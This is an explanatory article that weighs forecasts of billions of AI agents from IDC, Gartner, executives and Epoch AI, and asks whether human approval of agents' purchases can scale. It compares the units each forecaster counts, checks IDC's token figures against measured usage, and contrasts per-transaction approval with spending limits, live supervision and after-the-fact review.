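# Projections of billions of AI agents in the economy, and whether human oversight can scale to them

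## What do the projections claim, and what do their terms mean?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act along the way, for example by calling an online service or spending money. A program that finds a pair of shoes, pays for them and arranges the return if they don't fit would qualify, but a chatbot that only recommends the shoes would not. Companies released most of today's well-known agents in 2024 and 2025, and executives and analysts have been forecasting their numbers since. The forecasts tend to claim that agents will number in the billions or outnumber people, and that nobody will then be able to approve each purchase an agent makes.

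The claims about numbers are not equivalent. Fortune (2024) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected hundreds of millions if not billions of agents, more than there are people. Malinga (2026), in *AI agents to outnumber humans online by 2029*, reported a speech by the investor Andile Ngcaba, who expects agents to outnumber humans on the internet before 2030. U.Today's *Armstrong* (2026) reports a narrower prediction by Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that "very soon" more agents than humans will be making transactions. It also reports that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, expects agents to make a million times more payments than humans do. Both men expect these payments to run on cryptocurrency, which is their business, and that is a reason to give their predictions somewhat less weight. Agents could outnumber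 people while buying very little, and a few thousand very busy agents could in principle make more payments than everyone alive.

The claim about approval rests on people's limited time, and its proponents give different reasons for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes agents that transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". Its argument is largely about speed. An AI system can make thousands of decisions in an instant, much as trading algorithms respond to the stock market in fractions of a second, so a person watching live would often be too late. *The Agent Economy*, from the software company Splunk, emphasizes the number of small requests. An agent may chain dozens of requests to outside services in a single task, some costing less than a cent, and people won't approve each one.

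Neither reason depends much on how many agents exist. One fast agent can swamp its owner with requests, while a billion agents that each buy one thing a week for a different owner would send each owner one request a week. Whether people can keep up with approvals depends on the number of transactions per person and how long each transaction can wait.

### Why economists expect agents to buy and sell

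Two chapters in a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook explain why economists expect agents to enter markets as well as write code and summarise documents. The question of approving purchases arises mainly because of this expected role in markets.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market shape how people organise firms. These include the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Much of this is human labour, which an agent could do for the price of some computing. The chapter argues that because nobody enjoys this work for its own sake, people will hand it to an agent that chooses better than they would, or to one that chooses about as well or slightly worse but saves them a lot of effort.

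Once searching and haggling take almost no effort, people will also do more of both. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them far in advance; Shahidi and colleagues imagine one opening talks in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Some of the resulting deals would never have happened otherwise. The extra activity also burdens others. When AI makes it easy to tailor a job application, employers receive floods of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Websites face a similar flood of automated visits, and Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has responded by letting site owners charge agents for crawling their pages. Such charges turn a page view into a purchase, which is one way the number of transactions could grow much faster than the number of things people want.

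Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also expect agents to cut these costs by acting as personal shoppers and bargainers, but they spend more time on what could go wrong. No one can write down all their preferences, so the agent picks a basket of goods slightly different from the one the person wants. If many agents err in the same direction, prices also stop reflecting what people want. This price problem disappears when each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Independence is a strong assumption because the agents may be copies of the same model, as Hadfield and Koh point out when they discuss fragility in the wider economy.

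This gap is a reason to keep a person involved, but each request for approval uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question how much efficiency an economy gives up by keeping humans in the loop. They cite one experiment, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible arrangement. The task was fact-checking, though, where a wrong verdict doesn't lose anyone their savings. Shahidi and colleagues expect the answer to vary with how complicated the person's preferences are. Selling a home is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly trades price against speed, whereas a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things. Grocery shopping is probably among the easier tasks to delegate.

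### What forecasters count as one agent

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call existing definitions of an agent nebulous and use working criteria without trying to settle the definition. A system must operate with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change things in the world beyond the conversation, and adapt to new tasks.

The Index's requirement to adapt excludes many systems. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) give an example of agentic AI that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane and arranges a refill. This system would fail the Index's test because it does only one job. The Index also lists products, of which it has 30, so the coding tool Claude Code is a single entry however many people run it.

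Forecasts in the billions need a different unit, and forecasters use at least three.

One unit is the *deployed agent*, meaning an agent that someone has set up and uses, whether or not it is running at a given moment. The market research firm IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) uses this unit to project more than a billion agents by 2029, including agents built into ordinary business applications.

Estimates that start from hardware count *concurrent sessions*, each a continuously running instance of a model doing agent work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, defines an agent this way. A session that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, roughly the working hours of four full-time employees. Even with this definition, it can be unclear what counts as one agent. A benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis defines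 concurrency as the number of live agent clients, but one client can split its work among several subagents that send their own requests.

The last unit, the *account or wallet*, is easily the worst. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company got into the site's database and found 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Counts of crypto wallets have the same problem, because software can generate the key for a new wallet in milliseconds.

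An invented example shows how far apart these counts can be. Suppose a household has an agent that restocks its groceries once a week. The household is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. Each week the agent runs for ten minutes and takes 40 *actions*, which are single steps such as reading the shopping list, searching a shop's website or comparing two brands of rice. Four of these are *transactions*, actions that commit the principal to an exchange. Three are requests for data from services that track prices and stock, at a cent each, and the fourth is the $90 grocery order. The agent pays for the data from a crypto wallet and for the food through an account at the shop.

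| Unit | Count for the grocery agent |
|---|---|
| Deployed agents | 1 |
| Concurrent sessions, averaged over the week | about 0.001 |
| Accounts and wallets | 2 |
| Actions per week | 40 |
| Transactions per week | 4 |

The 0.001 is ten minutes divided by the 10,080 minutes in a week. About a thousand such households, if they spread their shopping evenly, would keep one session busy. A billion deployed agents of this sort would therefore need only about a million sessions, so a hardware estimate of a billion sessions describes about a thousand times as much work as a market forecast of a billion such agents. The spending is also uneven, since three of the four transactions total three cents.

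In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", recorded Boris Mann's complaint that "11 AI agents" is meaningless, about as informative as 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. That seems slightly too harsh. The number is informative, but only to a reader who knows what counts as one agent and has some idea of how busy each one is.

### Where a person's judgment can enter

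A member of the household can exercise judgment over the weekly shop at four points.

The most obvious form of oversight is *per-transaction approval*, which people in the field often call "human in the loop", where a person must approve each transaction before it takes effect. The grocery agent would send four approval requests a week, three of them for transactions of about a cent each.

Someone can instead set limits in advance, say $120 a week at two shops, and let the agent transact within them. This kind of authority is called a *mandate*, and it usually leaves the agent some discretion. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, illustrates this with a standing instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday.

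Under *supervision with power to intervene*, or "human on the loop", the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. The household might get a message when the agent places the order and have an hour to cancel. A bank would want stronger controls, and Davidovic and Tourpe discuss dashboards, manual overrides and "kill switches" that halt an agent's payments.

Finally, someone can review the receipt afterwards, send back the wrong cheese and tighten the limits for next week. Review can stop a mistake from recurring and sometimes repair it, but it may not recover a payment that has become legally final.

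Most serious proposals mix these. Davidovic and Tourpe would require a person to approve high-risk or high-value payments, and would leave much of the rest to fixed rules and audit trails. Singapore's government takes a similar approach. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, its digital ministry, MDDI, says organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data at the outset, then define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval. IMDA, the agency responsible for the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. It also wants organisations to audit the human oversight itself, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which is known as *automation bias*.

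If the household required its approval only for purchases above one dollar, it would see the $90 order and none of the data requests. Its *escalation rate*, the share of transactions sent to a person for a decision, would be one in four, but it would still review nearly all the spending.

"Oversight cannot scale" is a much stronger claim than "per-transaction approval cannot scale". The work of approving grows with every transaction. The work of setting limits grows with the number of mandates, which may be one per household however often the agent buys, and the work of review depends on how many records someone chooses to check. Splunk's point about tiny payments applies only to approval. The argument from speed also applies to live supervision, because a stop button is little use once the money has gone. Tomašev and colleagues write that real-time oversight "will often be impossible" and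 conclude that people must put guardrails in place beforehand, which still relies on human judgment but exercises it earlier.

Anyone who claims that oversight as a whole cannot scale would have to show that advance limits and later review also fail. They may well fail. For example, a $120 spending cap would let through $110 of the wrong groceries every week, and a household that never reads its receipts might not notice for months. More time to approve purchases would help only if someone checked the basket first.

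## How many AI agents are forecast, and what is being counted?

Microsoft has promoted a forecast of 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. A footnote in slides on the website of NetNordic (2025), an IT company, attributes the number to a short paper that IDC wrote in May 2025 and Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft quoted the number that month at its developer conference, where it launched tools for building agents and getting them to work together, according to ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025). Microsoft was selling agents as well as sponsoring the forecast, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the forecast wrong. It's also unclear what IDC counted. In VKTR's account of the conference, *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), a Microsoft executive describes the 1.3 billion agents as being in businesses, so the number probably excludes personal agents.

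IDC's forecast of a billion agents by 2029 comes from a more detailed model, whose first results it published in December 2025. That would be 40 times the number in 2025. Together the agents would carry out 217 billion actions a day, or about 217 per agent and 25 for every person alive. IDC doesn't estimate how many of these actions would be purchases. On one slide, it describes the billion as agents active per day, so the household grocery agent in the earlier example, which runs once a week, would be counted on one day in seven.

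A household's shopping agent may not be counted at all, because it doesn't fit any of the four kinds of business agent that IDC's China team described in early 2026. Some business agents come inside software that a firm already has, such as a sales database, and these are the most common today. Others are standalone products that work across several systems, or custom agents that developers write from scratch for sensitive work. Employees build the rest on "low-code" platforms, which need little or no programming. IDC expects this last kind to be the most numerous by 2030, and in China alone to grow from three million in 2026 to 200 million in 2031, as Dou reports in *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*. An employee who builds five agents adds five to the total, provided someone uses them.

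The China team also extended the forecast by a year, from 28.6 million active agents in 2025 to 2.216 billion in 2030. At least two later reports repeat this forecast rather than offering a new estimate. LongPort's *From Token to DAA* (2026) reports that IDC presented it in July 2026 as a forecast of "daily active agents". Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had proposed this metric two months earlier. *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as a count of agents that complete useful tasks each day. Baidu sells agents, and Li thinks the worldwide total could eventually pass 10 billion. In September IDC published the forecast again with Inspur, which makes the servers that agents run on. WAM's *China’s active AI agents projected to reach 197 million by 2030* (2026) gives that report's figures as 79.4 million agents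 worldwide in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030.

The press has also reported some of the model's estimates as counts. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) states that China "had" 4.95 million active agents in 2026. But in July IDC still described its worldwide figure for 2026 as an expectation, so the Chinese figure is probably an estimate too.

### More agents than people

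A billion agents in 2029 would be about one for every eight people, and 2.2 billion in 2030 would be about one for every four. Neither forecast supports the claim that agents will soon outnumber humans.

A forecast by Gartner, IDC's main rival, does support it. In September 2026 Gartner predicted that people, companies and governments would create more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030, according to IT-Online's *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions* (2026). This is about 1.2 agents per person and four and a half times IDC's figure for the same year. The gap could arise partly because Gartner includes agents that individuals make, and partly because it counts agents "created" while IDC counts agents active on a given day. Someone who starts a new agent for every errand and then discards it might create hundreds a year but never have more than one active. Gartner's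 point was that agents will "clog" public services by finding and applying for benefits their owners qualify for, which seems likely enough but could happen with far fewer than 10 billion agents.

The executives' predictions are less precise. In March 2026, Brian Armstrong predicted that transacting agents would "very soon" outnumber humans. Even if all of IDC's 79.4 million agents for that year made transactions, they would equal only about 1% of the human population. According to U.Today, Armstrong's reason was that an agent can't open a bank account but can own a crypto wallet, which concerns where agents will keep their money and has little bearing on how many there will be. Jeremy Allaire, who runs Circle, the issuer of a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, expects "literally billions" of agents in three to five years. His prediction would still be right if IDC's and Gartner's forecasts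 were both wrong by a factor of two.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at a conference in March 2026 that in ten years the company would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents, or 100 agents per employee. Nvidia had 42,000 employees at the time, according to Angelo (2026) in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*. Nvidia sells the chips that most agents run on, and it launched a toolkit for building agents at the same conference. The ratio of 100 to 1 looks more like a round number than an estimate. Huang expects these agents to work around the clock, which would make them concurrent sessions, a much bigger unit than IDC's. In principle, 7.5 million sessions running nonstop could handle weekly grocery orders for about 7.5 billion households.

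For comparison, the chief executive of McKinsey, a consulting firm with a strong incentive to look advanced, says it has about 25,000 agents and 40,000 employees, or a little over six agents for every ten people.

| Forecast | Made | Number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, for Microsoft | May 2025 | 1.3 billion by 2028 | 1 agent per 6 or 7 people |
| IDC | December 2025 | over 1 billion active per day by 2029 | 1 agent per 8 people |
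| IDC | 2026 | 2.2 billion by 2030 | 1 agent per 4 people |
| Jensen Huang | March 2026 | 7.5 million at Nvidia by about 2036 | 100 agents per employee |
| Gartner | April 2026 | over 150,000 per Global Fortune 500 company by 2028 | roughly 1 agent per employee |
| Gartner | September 2026 | over 10 billion by the end of 2030 | 1.2 agents per person |

### Gartner's 150,000 agents per company

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average company in the Global Fortune 500, the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Across all 500 companies, the total would rise from under 7,500 agents to more than 75 million, a more than 10,000-fold increase in three years.

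IDC's figures make this forecast hard to believe, at least if it counts only one kind of thing. IDC puts the world total at 28.6 million agents in 2025. If its forecast grows at a steady rate from 2026 to 2030, the total will be about 420 million in 2028. By the two firms' numbers, the 500 largest companies had at most one in every 3,800 of the world's agents in 2025 and would have more than one in six by 2028. IDC also expects far slower growth at big companies. In December 2025, it forecast that agent use among the Global 2000, another list of very large companies, would increase tenfold by 2027. That would take a company from 15 agents to 150, and its total would then have to grow another thousandfold in 2028 alone.

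The figure of 15 is more likely to be the problem than the 150,000. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its customers had made more than a million custom agents in a single quarter, and most of the largest American companies were using its agent-building tool. Some of those agents may never have been used, but it would be odd if the typical giant company had ended the year with fewer than 15. Gartner may have counted only agents that an IT department had built and approved. The 150,000 comes to roughly one agent per employee, since companies on the list employ well over 100,000 people on average. That fits a future in which employees make their own agents or get them with their office software. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) reports that Gartner's Max Goss linked the growth to AI features in Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, and that the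 estimate rests on several surveys and on usage data. Gartner's announcement doesn't define an agent, so this reading is only a guess. If it is right, much of the 10,000-fold growth comes from a change in what counts as an agent, and the 150,000 is more plausible than it looks.

Gartner also has a commercial interest in its forecast. It published the number while presenting six steps for controlling "agent sprawl", a problem on which it advises clients, and a higher forecast makes that problem look bigger. Even with such numbers, Goss expects humans to stay in the loop over the next two years, mainly for reasons of security and governance. IDC forecasts fewer agents but is more willing to give up human approvals. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) tells companies to move from human in the loop to human on the loop, although chief executives should still decide where people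 must keep the right of approval.

If growth is steady, IDC's current forecast implies about a third of the 1.3 billion agents it forecast for 2028 in its work for Microsoft, and doesn't reach 1.3 billion until some time in 2029. The two forecasts may define agents differently. If they don't, IDC has pushed the date back by more than a year, while Microsoft was still showing the old number in November 2025.

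### Seventeen tokens per action

IDC's model can also be checked for internal consistency, because IDC estimates that its billion agents would use 3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls" of computing a day in 2029. A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, that a model reads or writes. A call is a request from one program to another, and a single call to an AI model can contain thousands of tokens. IDC's label doesn't make clear which of the two is being counted. Perilli's slides don't either, because they label the same 3.7 trillion "Tokens/day", but a footnote defines a TeraToken as a trillion "tokens/calls".

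If the unit is tokens, 3.7 trillion tokens for 217 billion actions is about 17 tokens per action, or roughly a dozen words. That is too few for an agent to read its instructions, look at the situation and decide what to do. If the unit is calls, each action involves about 17 requests, which is a lot for a single step but possible.

IDC's cost forecast also suggests that its figure counts calls rather than tokens, or else is a mistake. IDC expects all this to cost a little over $68 billion a year, which would be about $50 per million tokens if the figure counted tokens. Developers already pay far less than that. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many AI models, takes a fee of about 5%. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts its revenue at $140 million a year and its traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, so its customers pay roughly $1 per million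 tokens. IDC surely doesn't expect a fiftyfold price increase, especially as it forecasts that the cost of an action will fall by 87%.

IDC's forecast for 2030 makes a mistake more likely. The China team expects agents to perform 415 trillion tasks that year and use 152,667 "PetaTokens", where a PetaToken is a thousand trillion tokens. The number of tasks follows on reasonably well from 2029, when 217 billion actions a day would add up to 79 trillion for the year. The tokens don't follow at all:

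| Year | Actions or tasks in the year | Tokens in the year, if the unit is tokens | Tokens per action or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 billion | 500 billion | 11 |
| 2029 | 79 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 17 |
| 2030 | 415 trillion | 153 million trillion | 368,000 |

The forecasts imply that an agent would use 17 tokens per action in 2029 and 368,000 per task in 2030. The second number is realistic for a long piece of work, but not for each of 415 trillion tasks. At a dollar per million tokens, those tasks would cost about $150 trillion a year, more than the output of the world economy. Prices would have to fall about a thousandfold to bring the bill down to $150 billion. The China team's stated growth rate of 3,418% a year also doesn't match its own totals for 2025 and 2030, which would require nearly 4,900% a year.

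None of this shows that the forecast of a billion agents is wrong. The counts of agents and actions are consistent across IDC's publications, and the model may well calculate tokens separately. But the token figures are not a reliable guide to how busy the agents will be. They are also the only part of the model that an outsider can easily compare with measured data, and they are far from matching it.

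### What agents use now

OpenRouter publishes some of the best data on agent activity. In August 2026, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens on the service and humans 1.4 trillion, both as seven-day averages, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These must be daily figures, although *AI AgentInference & Performance* (2026) treats them as weekly totals. Sacra reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alone handle 3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, or 21 trillion a week, which is more than twice the combined 8.7 trillion for agents and humans. Sacra's total for OpenRouter, 250 trillion tokens a month, is a little over 8 trillion a day, close to that combined figure.

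Agents on one service, OpenRouter, were therefore already using twice as many tokens a day as IDC seems to expect from a billion agents in 2029. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's AI use. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) reports that Google alone processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or about 100 trillion a day. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) cites official data showing that China had reached that daily total by March. These totals cover all AI use, including chatbots, so they don't measure agents, but they show that 3.7 trillion tokens is a small fraction of overall use.

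IDC's starting point is just as far off. Its figure for all agents worldwide over the whole of 2025 is 500 billion tokens. Agents on OpenRouter alone used roughly that many a day in February 2026, calculated from the 14-fold growth in their traffic between early February, when it overtook human traffic, and August.

Saying that "agents use five times as many tokens as people" exaggerates how much agents do. More than 85% of the agents' tokens are cached, meaning that the model has already processed the same text and the provider has kept the result. This happens because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Providers charge much less for cached text, and *AI AgentInference & Performance* estimates that agents' bills are only about twice those of humans. Excluding cached text, agents use at most about 1.1 trillion tokens a day, which is less than the human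 total, although some of the human total is surely cached as well.

OpenRouter also has to guess which customers are agents. It scores each customer's access key on seven signals, such as how often the model calls outside tools and the length of the gaps between requests, then labels the key agentic, human or mixed. Mixed traffic grew nearly fivefold over the same six months, and the agents' lead depends partly on how much of that traffic actually comes from agents. The most widely shared chart of these figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

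Even perfect traffic data wouldn't show how many agents there are. A single coding agent that rereads a large program all night could use more tokens than thousands of agents that buy groceries, without buying anything itself. Epoch AI's estimate from the world's supply of chips avoids some of these problems by counting concurrent sessions, but it also measures how much work agents could do, not how many decisions they would leave to people.

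### How earlier forecasts have done

It is too early to check most of these forecasts because their target dates are 2028 or later, but one older prediction has reached its date. In late 2024, IDC predicted that half of all organisations would be using agents for specific business functions by 2025. In December 2025, IDC found that 40% of American enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had agents in production. The prediction was too high, but not by a huge margin, and having agents in production is a stricter test than using them.

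Adoption may have caught up soon afterwards. In an IDC survey covering the period to July 2026, 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents, in an average of 11 production workflows (*AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029*, IT-Online, 2026). A rise from 40% to 95% in well under a year would be remarkable, and the surveys may have differed in their questions and in the companies they covered. In April, *IDC Highlights New AI Research at Directions 2026* (Whalen, 2026) still described most enterprise adoption as early and uneven. It also forecast that agent deployments would reach "the billions" by 2029, whereas IDC's model has them only just reaching one billion.

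The average of 11 workflows is also a reason to be cautious about the larger numbers. It is far below Gartner's 150,000 agents, even allowing for the fact that one workflow can involve many agents and that the survey covers many companies smaller than the Global Fortune 500. Most of the growth that Gartner expects would have to come in the next two years.

Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner (2026) added in July that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive. The number of agents could still grow rapidly, because when agents cost almost nothing to make, a company can abandon half of them and still have more than it did the year before. Abandoned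 agents make few purchases, but they still need some oversight because they may keep their access to the company's accounts until someone removes it. One of Gartner's six steps is to review agents and retire the redundant ones.

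## How many agents could the world's AI chips run?

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many concurrent sessions the world's AI chips could run, regardless of what companies plan to deploy. According to its *Economic impact of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million sessions of frontier models, the most capable ones available. Li and Bye put the number at about 1.9 billion if the same hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that needs far less computing.

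### From memory to sessions

Li and Bye multiply two numbers: how many chips there will be, and how many sessions each can run.

Li and Bye estimate the number of AI chips from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory beside the processor that hold the data it is working on. Manufacturers can't make enough HBM, and the shortage limits how many AI chips they can produce. Li and Bye took projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300s, a high-end Nvidia chip, that memory could supply. Some of the memory will go into other chips, so they express the result in "GB300-equivalents". Each GB300 carries about 288 gigabytes, so a million gigabytes of HBM would be enough for roughly 3,500.

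The number of sessions per chip is harder to pin down, because it depends on the model and on how slowly an agent is allowed to run. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye used benchmarks of chips serving the model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one such benchmark, which replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public code, some of them 200 turns long. The testers keep doubling the number of simultaneous agents until the agents become too slow, then find the exact maximum. The minimum acceptable speed can be 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, and the same chips can support more agents at 20 than at 180.

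Outsiders can't run this test on closed frontier models because the labs keep their sizes secret. Epoch AI probably worked around this by using the cost of an hour of agent work, which it lists among its inputs. The secrecy may also explain why the top of the range for frontier models is five times the bottom.

Memory also limits how many sessions each chip can run. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything in the session so far, so the chip stores its results for that text in memory, in what is called the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All the sessions on a rack of 72 chips can share one copy of the parameters, which takes up 500 gigabytes. Each session also needs its own cache, which takes 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens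 and so about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000, a length that coding sessions easily reach. A rack of GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for about 4,500 of these long sessions.

Memory speed reduces that number further. For every new token, the chips must reread the parameters and all the caches. At 35 tokens a second, a rack has a 35th of a second for each read. At its rated speed it could read 16 terabytes in that time, but Epoch AI estimated from 111 benchmark runs that real systems reach about 30% of the rated speed, which gives 5 terabytes. This is enough for roughly 1,000 long sessions per rack, or 14 per chip. A technique called speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, can raise output up to threefold. The figure of 14 is only a rough illustration for one model. Longer sessions or a bigger model would mean fewer agents,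 because the chips would have more data to read for each token.

### From sessions to working hours

A session that runs continuously covers 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. Multiplying the number of sessions by 4.2 therefore gives the number of full-time equivalents.

| | Frontier models, low | Frontier models, high | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
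| Concurrent sessions | 33 million | 171 million | 1.9 billion |
| Full-time equivalents | about 140 million | about 700 million | about 8 billion |
| Sessions on a fifth of the chips | 7 million | 34 million | 380 million |

Even the low figure is more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States, about 100 million, and 8 billion is close to the number of people alive. But this conversion is based only on hours. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

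A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. It first estimated how many tokens the company's models produced each day. OpenAI's computing power for running models was equal to about 480,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, which was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages plus an allowance for use by outside developers, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

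The estimate also depends on how many tokens make up a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's would have given only about 100,000.

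The 7 million can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures, because it covers one company's chips in 2025 and the newer estimate covers the world's through 2027. But the token method offers a check on the conversion to hours. A session that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million a day. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, this equals between 0.4 and 3.8 eight-hour days of human work, while counting the session's 24 hours gives three. Counting hours therefore seems to overstate programming work slightly, unless newer models need fewer tokens for the same job. It probably understates translation work, because GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would.

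### How sessions relate to deployed agents

These figures are not forecasts of how many agents people will deploy. An agent waiting for its next task is only stored text and settings, so it needs no AI chip, and the chip can serve other agents in the meantime. If each session served about a thousand household grocery agents, 33 million sessions could serve 33 billion, or four for every person alive. The same capacity could run each of IDC's billion agents for 48 minutes a day, and the high figure of 171 million sessions would allow four hours. Hardware is therefore unlikely to keep IDC's forecast from coming true.

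This arithmetic assumes that agents spread their work evenly across the day. But people tend to want things done at similar times, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

Companies also use AI chips to train models, run experiments, answer chatbot questions and summarise search results. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make several of the best-known frontier models, together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing that year. If a fifth of the chips shipped through 2027 ran frontier agents, they would support 7 to 34 million sessions.

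The number could also exceed 171 million, because the estimate leaves out chips that shipped before 2025 and better software could fit more sessions onto each chip. Artificial Analysis found that the settings for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after its release.

### What could change the estimate

The choice of model matters most. Switching from frontier models to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of sessions by 11 to 58. A company that wants an agent to redesign its software will probably pay for a frontier model. Buying the same groceries every week is much easier, and a small model may do it well enough, so the estimates in the billions are arguably a better guide to how many shopping agents the chips could run at once.

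Context length, the amount of text a model has to process at once, also has a large effect. Epoch AI calculated how fast Kimi K2.6 could write if it ran on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It could write 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. Making the request 16 times longer therefore cuts output by a factor of 40.

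That drop probably exaggerates the problem for agents, because the calculation is based on processing the whole text of every request from scratch. In Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's (2026) benchmark in *AgentX*, sessions run to more than a million tokens, and over 95% of the text comes from the cache. But the cache takes up memory. On Kimi K2.6's figures, a million-token session would need 35 gigabytes, about an eighth of a GB300's memory. Tom's Hardware reports that caches are outgrowing the HBM on the chips.

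The calculation counts memory that factories ship, but Li and Bye warn that companies may not build data centres fast enough to use it. Electricity could also limit the number of agents. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, an AMD system running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 3,551 agents per megawatt, according to Forkast. At that rate, 1.9 billion sessions would need about 535 gigawatts for the chips alone, which is more than the United States uses on average. Nvidia's newest systems are more efficient, and the AMD settings had room for improvement, but even a system five times as efficient as the AMD one would need over 100 gigawatts, excluding cooling.

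More memory is also unlikely to arrive early. Only three companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that the chairman of SK Group, which owns one of the three, expects global demand to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030. He benefits from high memory prices, but his customers seem to agree that there is a shortage, since Apple, Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo have all raised prices on their devices.

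Falling prices, however, suggest that the same chips could soon run many more agents. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the hardware needed for today's frontier work fell as quickly, the range of 33 to 171 million sessions would become 430 million to 2.2 billion within a year, about the same as the range for DeepSeek V4 Pro now. But prices also depend on profit margins, so they are an imperfect guide to hardware needs. The main example in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* is the cost of answering one multiple-choice science question, a much simpler job than running an agent for an hour. Many customers will also move to the newest and largest models as soon as they can, which will use up some of the savings.

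### Whether demand is outrunning supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of computing was likely near. It estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Google's token count had grown roughly tenfold a year, as had the total for all providers, as estimated by the newsletter Exponential View.

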